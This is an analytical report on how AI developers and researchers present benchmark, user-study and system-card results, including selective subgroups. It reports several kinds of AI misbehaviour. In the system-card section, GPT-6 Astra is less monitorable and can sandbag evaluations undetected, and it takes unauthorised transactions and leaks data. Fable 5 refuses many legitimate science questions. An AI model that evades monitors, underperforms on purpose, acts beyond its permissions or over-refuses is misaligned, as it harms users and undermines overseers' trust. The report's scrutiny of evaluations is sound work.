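In April 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark, the first of a new family of models. Fortune (2026) reported that the results Meta published with it were mixed. Muse Spark scored 42.8% on HealthBench Hard, a health benchmark, better than all its rivals. But it scored 89.5% on GPQA Diamond, where models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored between 92.7% and 94.3%. *Life After Llama*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reported that Muse Spark came fourth on the Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests run by Artificial Analysis.

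Meta highlighted its investment in health when it presented Muse Spark. It must have invested before it could test the finished model, so its interest in health probably did not begin with the good health score. Meta also acknowledged gaps in coding and long agent tasks, and said it would keep investing in both. The rating for Muse Spark is "cannot tell" because Meta named no overall result and its results on individual tests were mixed.

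Weiss (2026) reported that Meta claimed Muse Spark 1.1, released in July, did better than Google's latest Gemini in coding and reasoning, but compared it with older models from OpenAI and Anthropic. *Meta Sparks A Price War*, also in The Batch, describes the new model as strong on tool use but roughly second-tier overall. This case is "no match" under the four-part test because the model beat the rivals Meta had named.

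That verdict shows a weakness in part 2. The test uses the developer's stated comparison to stop critics from inventing a failure, but a developer can avoid failing by choosing weaker rivals. Meta had a possible reason for its choice, because it was selling Muse Spark 1.1 on price, and buyers of a cheap model may not be considering the most expensive ones. Readers could check whether a developer's choice of rivals changes from one launch to the next.

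The October launch looks at first like the clearest case of a developer stressing a favourable slice after a weak overall result. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced "a frontier model that leads on personal and professional agents". Four weeks later, Muse Wonder scored 44 on the Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36 on the Intelligence Index* (2026). The same firm scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65.

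But that comparison is unfair to Meta. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, so Meta could not have compared its model with it in October. The score of 44 also belongs to the weaker of two models that Meta launched together. The stronger, Muse Wonder Full, scored 56 at launch. Chen (2026) reported in *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* that it tied with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which scored 53. Only Claude Opus 5.5 did better, with 58.

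The index also changed between the two dates. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed three tests, added two and replaced or revised others. GPT-6 Astra scored 57 on the new version. The highest-placed model from any company other than Anthropic and OpenAI was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, on 50, so no Meta model scored above 50. The change in tests may have lowered Muse Wonder Full's score by several points, so the October and November scores aren't directly comparable.

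The evidence on agent tasks is less favourable than Meta's headline. On AutomationBench-AA, one of the index's tests of knowledge work, Muse Wonder did no better than Muse Ember, a much smaller Meta model that costs about a fiftieth as much per task. This is only one test, and its result also came after the launch.

In April, Meta said it wanted to improve at coding and long agent tasks, and in October it led with agents and coding. The grade is "no match" because parts 2 and 4 are not met. Part 4 fails because the emphasis followed a priority stated six months earlier. Part 2 fails because Meta reported leading results in those areas and its stronger model was near the top of an independent index.

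Meta also tried to show that the improvement was broad. It plotted a combined score on tasks it had targeted late in training against the average score on tasks it had not targeted. Muse Wonder Full did better on the untargeted tasks than the trend for an earlier model, Muse Spark 1.3, would predict. Because Meta chose both sets of tasks, this comparison is weaker evidence than an outsider's test, but a developer that wanted to hide poor general performance would have little reason to publish it.

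### The changes to GPT-6 Astra's figures

OpenAI published its launch post for GPT-6 Astra shortly after 2 p.m. on 3 September 2026, withdrew it, and republished it later that afternoon with different figures. Forlini compared copies saved by an internet archive with the live page and with a draft that OpenAI had sent to journalists. Some changes made Astra look better and others worse. The table shows the figures as of 4 September.

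| Test | Model | First figure | Later figures | Effect of the latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% | 2%, then 4.2% | None |
| Hallucination rate | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4%, then 12.2% | None |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78%, then 83% | Helps Astra |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5%, then 83% | None |
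| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | 98.6% (draft) | 99.99% | Helps Astra |
| Coding | GPT-6 Astra | 57.7% | 57.9% | Helps Astra |
| ExploitBench (OpenAI's version) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | Hurts Astra |
| HealthBench Professional | Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.6% | 58.1% | Hurts Astra |
| HealthBench Professional | Claude Opus 5 | 54.5% | 56.4% | Hurts Astra |

The changes in mathematics matter most, because OpenAI highlighted Astra's mathematical ability in its opening paragraph. Astra's score on FrontierMath Tier 4 stayed at 97.6%, but its lead over Claude Fable 5.1 went from about 10 points to 20 and then to 15. All the figures for this test match whole numbers of correct answers out of 41, which suggests that it had 41 questions. If so, Astra got 40 right, and Fable 5.1's total went from 36 to 32 and then to 34. With so few questions, a change of four answers would be enough to double Astra's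 lead.

OpenAI told Forlini that most scores vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the run. It said it had made the changes to give its best estimate of what users could get. That explanation fits ExploitBench, where OpenAI was considering a return to 5.5% because the higher score came from a reasoning setting that customers could not buy. The explanation does not account for the hallucination rate, which halved and then went back up.

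Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that developers can quickly rerun tests under different conditions to get higher scores. They also criticised the system card for giving almost no detail about the hallucination test, not even the number of questions. Vincent Sunn Chen, an engineer at the data company Snorkel AI, thought late changes were normal but wanted developers to state what had changed.

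The choice of test conditions affected Astra's results far more than the edits did. The makers of ARC-AGI-3 found that Astra scored 99.9% with a powerful set of software tools and 63% with the benchmark's standard set. The lower score was still the best of any publicly released model.

Astra was ahead in every version of the FrontierMath and hallucination figures, so the revisions did not salvage a losing result. A weak result elsewhere in the launch post could change the grade, but on the known comparisons the case fails part 2 and is graded "no match".

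### Missing tasks on SWE-bench Verified

A developer can also raise a score by leaving tasks out of the total. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, each a real problem reported in an open-source project. The model changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that OpenAI scored GPT-5 on 477 of the tasks and Anthropic scored Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. It calls such exclusions "fairly common".

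If a model solved a share *p* of the 477 tasks, its score *S* on all 500 must lie between two limits. At the lower limit it fails all 23 missing tasks, and at the upper limit it solves them all:

$$\frac{477p}{500} \le S \le \frac{477p + 23}{500} .$$

OpenAI reported that GPT-5 solved 74.9% of 477 tasks, or about 357. Its score on all 500 would have been between 71.5% and 76.1%, so excluding 23 tasks could have raised the score by at most 3.4 points or lowered it by at most 1.2. For any model, leaving out 23 tasks can change the score by at most 4.6 points, and leaving out 11, as Anthropic did, by at most 2.2.

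Leaving out the missing tasks would have raised GPT-5's score by 3.4 points only if it would have failed all of them. That would have been a large gain, since the best score on the benchmark rose by only 6 points over the following six months. If GPT-5 had solved half of the missing tasks, including them would have lowered its score by about 1 point.

Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks in its own tests and has checked how this affects scores. On the benchmark's public leaderboard, GPT-5 Mini solved 59.9% of all 500 tasks, and it would have scored 59.8% without those 16. At least one model had solved 11 of the 16, so they were not especially hard. OpenAI's 23 tasks may differ from these 16, but Epoch AI's check makes a large effect unlikely.

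The reason for the exclusions matters more than their number. Epoch AI drops tasks that do not run reliably on its computers, for example because a hidden test needs internet access. OpenAI had already described unreliable test environments as a known problem in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), a year before GPT-5. Dropping tasks for this reason is like leaving a hospital out of a trial because its scanner broke. The remaining tasks would be an outcome-defined subgroup only if the model's own behaviour decided which tasks counted. The problem was fixable, since Anthropic later repaired the faulty tasks and used all 500.

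### Why OpenAI stopped using the benchmark

OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified altogether in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to faulty tasks and to models having seen the answers.

OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). The hidden tests for 49 tasks required details that a correct solution did not need, such as a particular function name. The tests for another 26 checked for features that the task description never mentioned. The remaining seven had other faults.

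The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which it selected based on o3's failures. Faulty tasks are more likely than sound ones to be in that group. The audit shows that at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks (16%) had serious faults, which is still more than Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5% to 10%.

OpenAI also used GPT-5 to probe three models from different companies for memorized material, with up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting that the task never mentioned, and the model's reasoning included details of that setting recalled from the software's release notes.

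Later scores support OpenAI's case. *SLR-Eval* reports a best result of 97% in September 2026. If that score covers all 500 tasks, the model failed 15 and so passed at least 67 of the 82 faulty ones. Either many of those tasks were easier to pass than the engineers thought, or the model had information about what the hidden tests required.

OpenAI gave a much better justification for dropping the benchmark than developers give for most benchmarks they omit. It published an audit with detailed evidence against the benchmark, which it had helped to create, and named a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, on which others could check its models. The timing doesn't rule out that OpenAI dropped the benchmark because its models no longer looked good on it, as OpenAI noted that progress on it had slowed.

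### Refused tasks and Claude Fable 5

For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which tasks counted depended on how the product behaved. Classifier programs screened every request for topics in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI engineering. In Anthropic's apps, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the flagged requests. Software developers using the model's programming interface got a refusal unless they had chosen to send such requests to Opus 4.8.

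Outside testers then had to decide how to score the flagged tasks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in The Batch, reports two scores from the testing firm Vals AI for Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.2% and ranked second when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions in its place. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, Fable 5 scored 55.6% and ranked 94th.

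The two scores also give a rough estimate of Fable 5's accuracy on the questions it answered itself. If both come from the same run, the 37.6-point gap between them consists of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 got right, so Fable 5 answered at most 62.4% of the questions. It got 55.6% of the full set right, so its accuracy on the ones it answered was at least 89%. A reporter could truthfully give the result as 93% with Opus 4.8's answers included, at least 89% on the questions Fable 5 answered, or 56% on the full set without Opus 4.8's help.

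The questions Fable 5 answered itself are a subgroup defined by outcome, like the patients who kept taking their pills in the invented heart trial. Trial researchers usually avoid the problem by analysing all patients in their randomly assigned groups, including those who stopped treatment. This intention-to-treat analysis measures the effect of offering the drug. Similarly, counting every task measures what users get when they turn to Fable 5. For people using Anthropic's apps, the count includes Opus 4.8's answers, and for software developers who have not arranged a substitute, it treats refusals as failures.

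AI testers do have one advantage over trial researchers. In the heart trial, nobody could tell which placebo patients would have stopped taking the drug, so there was no fair comparison group for those who continued. But a tester can give another model exactly the tasks that Fable 5 answered itself. The team behind Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, made this comparison:

| Tasks included | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 |
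|---|---|---|
| Only those Fable 5 answered itself | 22.8% | 23.8% |
| All, with help from Opus 4.8 | 22.0% | 24.0% |

GPT-5.5 did about equally well on both sets, so the classifiers had not left Fable 5 with noticeably easier tasks. The comparison on self-answered tasks is therefore fair to both models, although it covers only the topics that the classifiers let through. (The testers reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks. It passed 17.6% of the diverted ones, and a total of 22.0% would imply that only about 15% were diverted, so the figures may not all use the same count.)

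Outside testers made these scoring choices and published the alternatives side by side, so Anthropic did not use them to make a weak result look better. The case does show how much a developer could improve its reported result by counting only the tasks its model had answered.

### The six launches compared

Comparing each developer's launches does not show whether weak results caused its choice of emphasis. OpenAI led with conversation and factual knowledge when GPT-4.5 was weak at mathematics, and with mathematics when Astra was very strong at it. Selective display would produce this pattern, but so would honest descriptions of two different kinds of model. Meta's emphasis shifted from health in April to agents and coding in October, after it had announced that it would work on those two areas. Readers could tell these explanations apart only if each developer reported the same overall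 measure at every launch, and neither did.

The table covers only launches. It leaves out the missing and refused tasks, because in those cases no developer gave a favourable slice more prominence than an overall result.

| Launch | 1. Overall result or aim | 2. Disappointing | 3. Slice more prominent | 4. Chosen late, or no earlier plan | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | General claim to be "smarter" | Depends on the tests | Yes, facts and conversation | Yes, by default | Cannot tell |
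| Llama 4 Maverick, April 2025 | Arena score from another version | Unknown | No, an overall score | Yes, on LeCun's account | Cannot tell |
| Muse Spark, April 2026 | None named | Depends on the tests | Partly, health | Probably not | Cannot tell |
| Muse Spark 1.1, July 2026 | Aim stated in April | No, against the rivals Meta chose | Unclear | No | No match |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | None named | No, on the known comparisons | Yes, mathematics | Yes, by default | No match |
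| Muse Wonder, October 2026 | Aim stated in April | No | Yes, agent tasks | No | No match |

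## How do reports treat subgroups when a study of AI users disappoints?

In three prominent randomised studies of people using AI, the researchers put the disappointing main result first and the more favourable details after it. Commentators were less careful, and some used a single programmer's results to argue that AI tools help people once they have practised using them.

Studies of AI users resemble clinical trials much more than benchmark tests do, because researchers randomly choose which people can use AI, or which tasks they can use it for, and there is a main result that can disappoint.

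### Anthropic's study of programmers learning a new tool

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether AI help stops programmers from learning. Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Shen did the research as an Anthropic fellow. They recruited 52 programmers who used the Python language regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio. Half could ask an AI assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI help.

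Shen and Tamkin had registered their plan in advance and expected AI to speed up the work. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that chance could easily explain (P = 0.39). On the quiz, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67% (P = 0.01). (The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15%, which would put the second group at 65%.)

The researchers then watched screen recordings of the sessions and identified six ways participants had used the assistant. These six groups add up to 24 of the 26 people who had access to AI.

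| How participants used AI | Number | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Let the AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked a few questions, then let the AI take over | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
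| Relied on the AI to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

Shen and Tamkin called a pattern "high-scoring" if its members averaged 65% or more, and wrote in their abstract that the three high-scoring patterns "preserve learning outcomes". The 12 people in those groups averaged 69%, slightly more than the programmers without AI.

That comparison is between the best half of the AI group and the whole of the group without AI. The paper's figures imply that individual scores had a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points. Splitting the AI group in half by quiz score alone would therefore have given averages of about 67% and 33%. Grouping the programmers by behaviour gave 69% and 33%, so it separated high scores from low ones about as sharply as sorting by score would have. The top half of the programmers without AI would have averaged more than 80%.

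The six groups are also outcome-defined subgroups, because participants chose how to use the assistant after the study began. A programmer who understood Trio quickly could get by asking only about concepts, and would probably have done well on the quiz without AI too. A programmer who was stuck might paste in one error message after another.

The patterns are probably not just noise, though. If the patterns had nothing to do with learning, calling the best three of six small groups "high-scoring" would still have produced a gap of roughly 15 points by chance, but the actual gap was 37 points. So how people used AI was correlated with how much they learned, provided that knowledge of the scores did not influence the grouping. This does not show that a programmer who relies on AI to fix errors would learn more by asking about concepts instead.

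Shen and Tamkin came closest to salvaging a disappointing result when they discussed speed. They found no significant gain overall, but wrote in the abstract that participants who fully delegated the work "showed some productivity improvements". There were four such participants, and their finishing early is unsurprising because the AI wrote everything for them. Shen and Tamkin added in the same sentence that these participants learned less about the library as a result.

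Several facts count against a charge that Anthropic was salvaging a disappointing result. In its announcement, Anthropic reported the lower quiz scores before the patterns, gave the number of people in each group, and stated that the analysis "does not draw a causal link" between patterns and learning. It also published this evidence that AI help can stop programmers from learning even though it sells AI coding tools.

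The announcement still uses unsupported causal wording in places, such as the statement that how someone used AI "influenced how much information they retained". It then mentions the learning modes in Claude Code and ChatGPT. Anthropic benefits if readers conclude that the problem lies in how people use AI, because a company can sell a product that encourages better habits.

The study partly meets the four-part test. Its main results disappointed, and nothing shows that the researchers chose the six patterns in advance, but the favourable groups were no more prominent than the overall result. This is a mild case, since readers of the announcement learn the disappointing results first and can see how small the groups are.

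### Active Site's trial of beginners in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work that someone could misuse. Developers use such evidence for the risk assessments in their system cards. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the trial with funding from the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body founded by AI developers), Sentinel Bio, and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The first two funders each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, but none of the funders had authority over the trial's design.

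The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt five tasks. They randomly assigned 77 people to have access to leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to have access to the internet alone. The preregistered primary outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people with AI did this (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%).

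Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so AI might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

After seeing these results, the researchers fitted a statistical model that pooled data from all five tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and calculated an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all. They concluded in the abstract that AI models "were associated with a modest performance benefit". That wording is too firm, because the interval includes a 26% reduction in the likelihood of success.

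The pooled estimate is post hoc, but it includes every participant, so it is not a favourable subgroup. It uses more of the data than the primary outcome did, and the other models the researchers tried gave broadly similar results. It also addresses a different question, which is whether AI helps someone with a typical task. Such help is less worrying than helping them complete the whole sequence.

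Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps and found that the AI group was ahead at 21 of them. Active Site's public summary gives the count as 16 out of 17. Either count makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the steps in a task follow one another, and a person who gets far adds to the group's total at every step they complete. A few more people making a good start could put the AI group ahead at almost every step.

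The best result on a single task was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the others succeeded (P = 0.059). The researchers used a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit from AI, and did not correct for testing several tasks. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant (P = 0.025). AI could have affected attendance, but the two groups lost almost the same number of people (13 and 12), so any bias is probably small. Hong and colleagues wrote in their discussion that AI "did improve" performance on this task, citing the time and number of attempts people needed. The AI group succeeded about six days earlier (P = 0.02).

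Their analysis of actual subgroups was much more cautious. Before they knew who had been using AI, they registered a plan to test whether its effect depended on a participant's reasoning ability, biology experience or AI experience. They reported all three interaction tests, and none was significant (P = 0.90, 0.27 and 0.12). They also looked at how heavily people had used AI, as Shen and Tamkin had looked at styles of use, but found no clear link with success. Only one task produced enough successes to analyse, so these tests could have missed real differences.

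The pooled estimate suggests that the product might help people do dangerous work, so unlike a drug company's favourable subgroup, it does not make the developers whose industry body helped pay for the trial look good. Active Site may have an interest in the more worrying reading, since it wants to repeat such trials and is looking for funders. But the estimate is also worth reporting because, after a null result from a small trial, anyone responsible for safety needs to know how large an effect could still exist.

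A co-author of the trial also acknowledged its reassuring side, writing in a post for the research organisation METR that the result had led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. The co-author warned that trials like this may understate what people can do with AI in the real world, partly because many participants were slow to learn how to use it.

### METR's trial and the programmer with 50 hours' practice

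*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do. The trial included 16 programmers working on large software projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers decided at random whether they could use AI on each one.

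The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). After the trial, they still believed that AI had made them 20% faster.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown, partly by splitting the data into subsets. They warned readers not to rely on any one of these analyses, because the trial was too small for so many comparisons. One chart grouped tasks by how many hours the programmer had spent using Cursor, an AI code editor. Results did not clearly improve over the first 50 hours. Beyond 50 hours, tasks took about 25% less time with AI, but one programmer did all of those tasks.

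Fortune opened its report on the trial with the overall slowdown, while some who write for programmers gave more weight to the exception. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?* highlighted this programmer's "very impressive" 38% speed increase, though it conceded that one person is not very representative. (Finishing in 25% less time means working about a third faster, so the two figures roughly agree.) It also quoted the software engineer Simon Willison, whose intuition was that the trial mainly showed how much there is to learn about programming with AI.

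Trunk, a company that sells tools to programmers, told readers to "put in the reps" and wrote that the data "actually backs this up". It then acknowledged that one programmer's results were "a signal" and not conclusive. The blogger Goedecke argued against this reading, pointing out that the programmers did not get faster with AI during the trial and that those with earlier experience of AI tools did no better than the rest.

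Soon after Becker and colleagues published the paper, a second programmer told them of having misreported earlier experience with Cursor, which was actually more than 100 hours. This programmer had been slower with AI. Adding those tasks to the category for more than 50 hours changes the estimated time saving from about 25% to roughly zero.

Practice with AI may still matter, but this trial could not show that it does. Even results from a much larger group of experienced users would be hard to interpret because, as Becker and colleagues note, people who rely on AI for a long time may get worse at working without it. AI would then appear to save them time partly because they had become slower without it.

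### METR's later studies

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools and 57 programmers. In February 2026, METR (2026) published the results separately for those who had taken part before and those who had not:

| Programmers | Number | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the first trial | 10 | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| Newly recruited | 47 | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

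Neither result is significant, yet Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, had to correct posts claiming that METR had found an 18% boost in productivity. Those posts used the better of the two results, which came from only ten people. An interaction test on METR's figures gives a P value of about 0.3, so there is little sign that the two groups of programmers really differed. Combining the two results gives a saving of about 6%, which chance could also explain.

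METR did not present the 18% as its finding. It called the data "only very weak evidence" about the size of any gain, mainly because programmers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed were holding back tasks they did not want to do without it. Others were less likely to finish a task when they could not use AI, so the tasks with recorded times were partly a subgroup defined by outcome. METR thinks the missing people and tasks were often those AI helps most. If so, the true saving was larger than the trial's estimate.

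METR's wording was sometimes less careful. In its progress report for the same month, METR (2026) wrote that the new data "suggests that more recent AI models cause material acceleration", but immediately added that the method had become unreliable.

METR has since tried other methods, including a survey of 349 technical workers (METR, 2026). The typical respondent believed AI had tripled their speed and made their work between 1.4 and 2 times as valuable. METR doubts the size of these estimates, partly because the programmers in its first trial had badly misjudged their own speed.

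METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on 30 November, avoids some of the problems with the second trial. METR gave everyone the same programming task and randomly assigned them to one of two Claude models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Participants therefore could not hold back tasks, and none had to work without AI. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight. Such a large gain from a newer model makes the slowdown of early 2025 a poor guide to current tools, although the pilot did not measure the benefit of AI over no AI.

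### Who gained from the more favourable reading?

| | Anthropic's skill study | Active Site's trial | METR's first trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main outcome | Speed and quiz score, registered in advance | Completing three core tasks, registered in advance | Time taken on tasks listed before randomisation |
| What led the researchers' findings | Lower quiz scores with AI | No significant difference | Tasks took 19% longer with AI |
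| Alternative reading | Some ways of using AI preserve learning | AI may help with a typical task | AI saves time after enough practice |
| Who promoted it | The researchers and Anthropic | The researchers | Outside commentators |
| Who gained from it | Companies that sell AI assistants | Organisations seeking funds to study AI risks | Companies that sell tools to programmers |

Anthropic led with the low quiz scores although it had a commercial reason to lead with the high-scoring patterns, so money does not explain what the researchers put first. The researchers in all three studies had fixed their main outcomes before they had results, and would have found it awkward to open with anything else. The commentators had not committed to an outcome in advance, and Trunk could turn one programmer's results into advice that suited its business.

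## How do system cards present safety results by category and population?

AI developers report declines in safety in their system cards more openly than they report weak benchmark results in their launch posts. But Google DeepMind has described a loss in milder words than a gain of the same size. OpenAI built several of its safety tests from the mistakes of older models, so almost any new model looks better on them. In tests for dangerous abilities, developers hope for a low score, so they are tempted to emphasise low results instead of high ones.

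### Why model cards divide results

Statisticians warn readers of clinical trials to distrust subgroup results, whereas AI has a tradition of encouraging them that goes back to the original proposal for model cards. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues asked developers to report a model's performance separately for different groups of people, such as men and women, and for combinations of groups, so that a good average would not hide a failure.

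Suppose an AI assistant handles harmful requests safely 99% of the time in English but only 70% of the time in Swahili. If 1,900 of the test requests are in English and 100 are in Swahili, its overall score is just under 98%, and someone who reads only that figure won't know that the assistant does much worse in Swahili.

The advice differs between the two fields because it guards against different mistakes. Readers of a trial report may believe in a benefit that appears in one subgroup only by chance, whereas readers of a model card may miss a harm to a small group. Chance can also make a group's result look worse than it is. If the assistant responded safely to 70% of requests in each of ten languages, and testers made 100 requests in each, the lowest score would typically be about seven points too low.

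When a developer reports results by language, its choice of which languages to include in the table and which to mention in the text can reveal a weakness or highlight a strength.

### Losses and gains in Google's cards

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), published in September, compares a new model with its predecessor, Gemini 3.7 Flash, on five automated tests.

| Test | Change in percentage points | Effect |
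|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers to text | −0.4 | Better |
| Unsafe answers across languages | +5.4 | Worse |
| Unsafe answers to images | 0.0 | None |
| Tone | +0.2 | Better |
| Unjustified refusals | +1.1 | Worse |

Google DeepMind reported the largest decline in the text above the table: "Safety performance across non-English languages regressed slightly relative to 3.7 Flash." It did not mention the smaller decline and said only that unjustified refusals were low.

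"Slightly" understates a decline of 5.4 points. In July, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* had reported an improvement of almost the same size, 5.45 points in multilingual safety, and said that the new model "outperforms" the old one. In August, *Gemini 3.7 Flash* described a model as performing similarly to its predecessor although its text safety was 1.17 points worse. The company revises its tests between cards, so the changes are not strictly comparable, but that doesn't explain why it uses stronger words for gains than for losses.

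Readers also can't tell how serious the September decline was, because the table gives only changes. A rise in unsafe answers from 2% to 7.4% would make them almost four times as common, while a rise from 40% to 45.4% would be a relative increase of about 14%. There are no separate results for each language either. In a test of ten equally weighted languages, an average loss of 5.4 points could come from a 54-point loss in one language and no change in the other nine, which is the kind of failure the 2019 proposal was meant to expose.

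Google DeepMind said that its automated results vary and that staff who checked the flagged answers found the losses were "overwhelmingly" either false positives or not egregious. This is reassuring about severity, but it doesn't explain the decline. The automated test presumably produced false positives for the old model too, and false positives that were equally common for both models would not affect the difference in their scores. A better check would have reviewers examine flagged answers from both models without knowing which model wrote them, and recalculate the change.

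### What OpenAI reported about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) divides many of its results by type of harm and gives separate results for users under 18. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on each of six topics that matter particularly for teenagers, such as self-harm and eating disorders.

Astra did worse on hate, one category of harmful requests that combined text and images. OpenAI wrote that results had generally improved and that "the regression on hate is not statistically significant", but did not say whether the improvements were significant. Elsewhere, it summed up all its safety evaluations by calling Astra "on par with or better than" Sol, which is true only if a non-significant decline counts as parity. With a confidence interval, readers could see how large the decline might be. OpenAI did give 95% intervals for one set of jailbreaks, which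 are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

OpenAI listed a more important decline among the seven points at the top of the card: "GPT-6 Astra's monitorability has decreased relative to GPT-5.6 Sol." Monitorability is how easily an overseer can detect misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Astra had more control over this reasoning than Sol and was less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on an evaluation without being caught. OpenAI noted in mitigation that these findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade its monitors.

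OpenAI was most thorough in its tests of Astra in realistic workplace software. It printed an overall rate of harmful actions and the rates for all seven categories, both with and without a "confirmation policy" that tells the model when to ask the user's permission. The policy is on by default. These are the overall rates and the two most common categories for Astra:

| Harmful actions | Policy | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
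|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | Off | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Overall | On | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | Off | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Unauthorised transactions | On | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Leaking data | Off | 14.1% | 4.3% |
| Leaking data | On | 8.8% | 4.5% |

A publicist could truthfully announce that unauthorised transactions fell by more than 80%, but they fell by about 40% with the policy on, which is how most users have it. OpenAI wrote that the policy further reduced Astra's overall rate. That is true, but the rate of data leaks rose slightly, from 4.3% to 4.5%. Readers can see this increase only because OpenAI published every category. It may well be due to chance, but they would need the number of tests to tell.

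A developer can recommend a favourable test without hiding its results on others, as OpenAI did with its health results. It advised readers to measure progress with HealthBench Professional, a test of AI help for clinicians. After a correction on 22 September, Astra's gain over Sol was largest on that test, at 4.2 points, compared with 3.5, 1.3 and zero on three other versions of HealthBench. OpenAI published all four results and said it recommended this version because gains on it had better predicted gains on its other, private tests.

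| | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Overall safety figure | None | Yes, for workplace tasks |
| Categories | Text, images, and languages combined | All seven for workplace tasks, six topics for under-18s |
| Declines named in the text | Multilingual safety | Hate in image tests, monitorability |
| Explanation | Mostly false positives or minor cases | Hate: not significant; monitorability: mainly adversarial tests |
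| Confidence intervals | None | On one set of jailbreaks |

Neither card is a case of salvaging. Google DeepMind put the multilingual decline directly after its summary of the overall result, and OpenAI's main safety results had improved. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 was similarly open, describing the results on harmful requests as "mixed compared with Claude Mythos 5". These few cards come from only three companies, and other developers may be less forthcoming.

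### Tests built from an older model's mistakes

OpenAI's choice of test questions may have done more than its wording to make Astra look good. The card's main safety benchmark consists of conversations built around cases that existing models did not handle well. The jailbreaks in its fixed set came from programs that OpenAI had instructed to jailbreak GPT models. Its test of factual errors used conversations in which users of earlier models had reported a mistake.

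These tests can show whether a developer has fixed known problems, but they are a poor way to compare an old model with a new one. Suppose two models are equally safe, and each mishandles a random 10% of requests. If the developer tests the new model on the requests that the old model mishandled, it will handle 90% of them safely and seem much safer than the old model, although it is not. OpenAI warned that the error rates do not represent ordinary use and that earlier models would be expected to do badly on the jailbreaks, but it still used such tests as evidence that Astra was safer.

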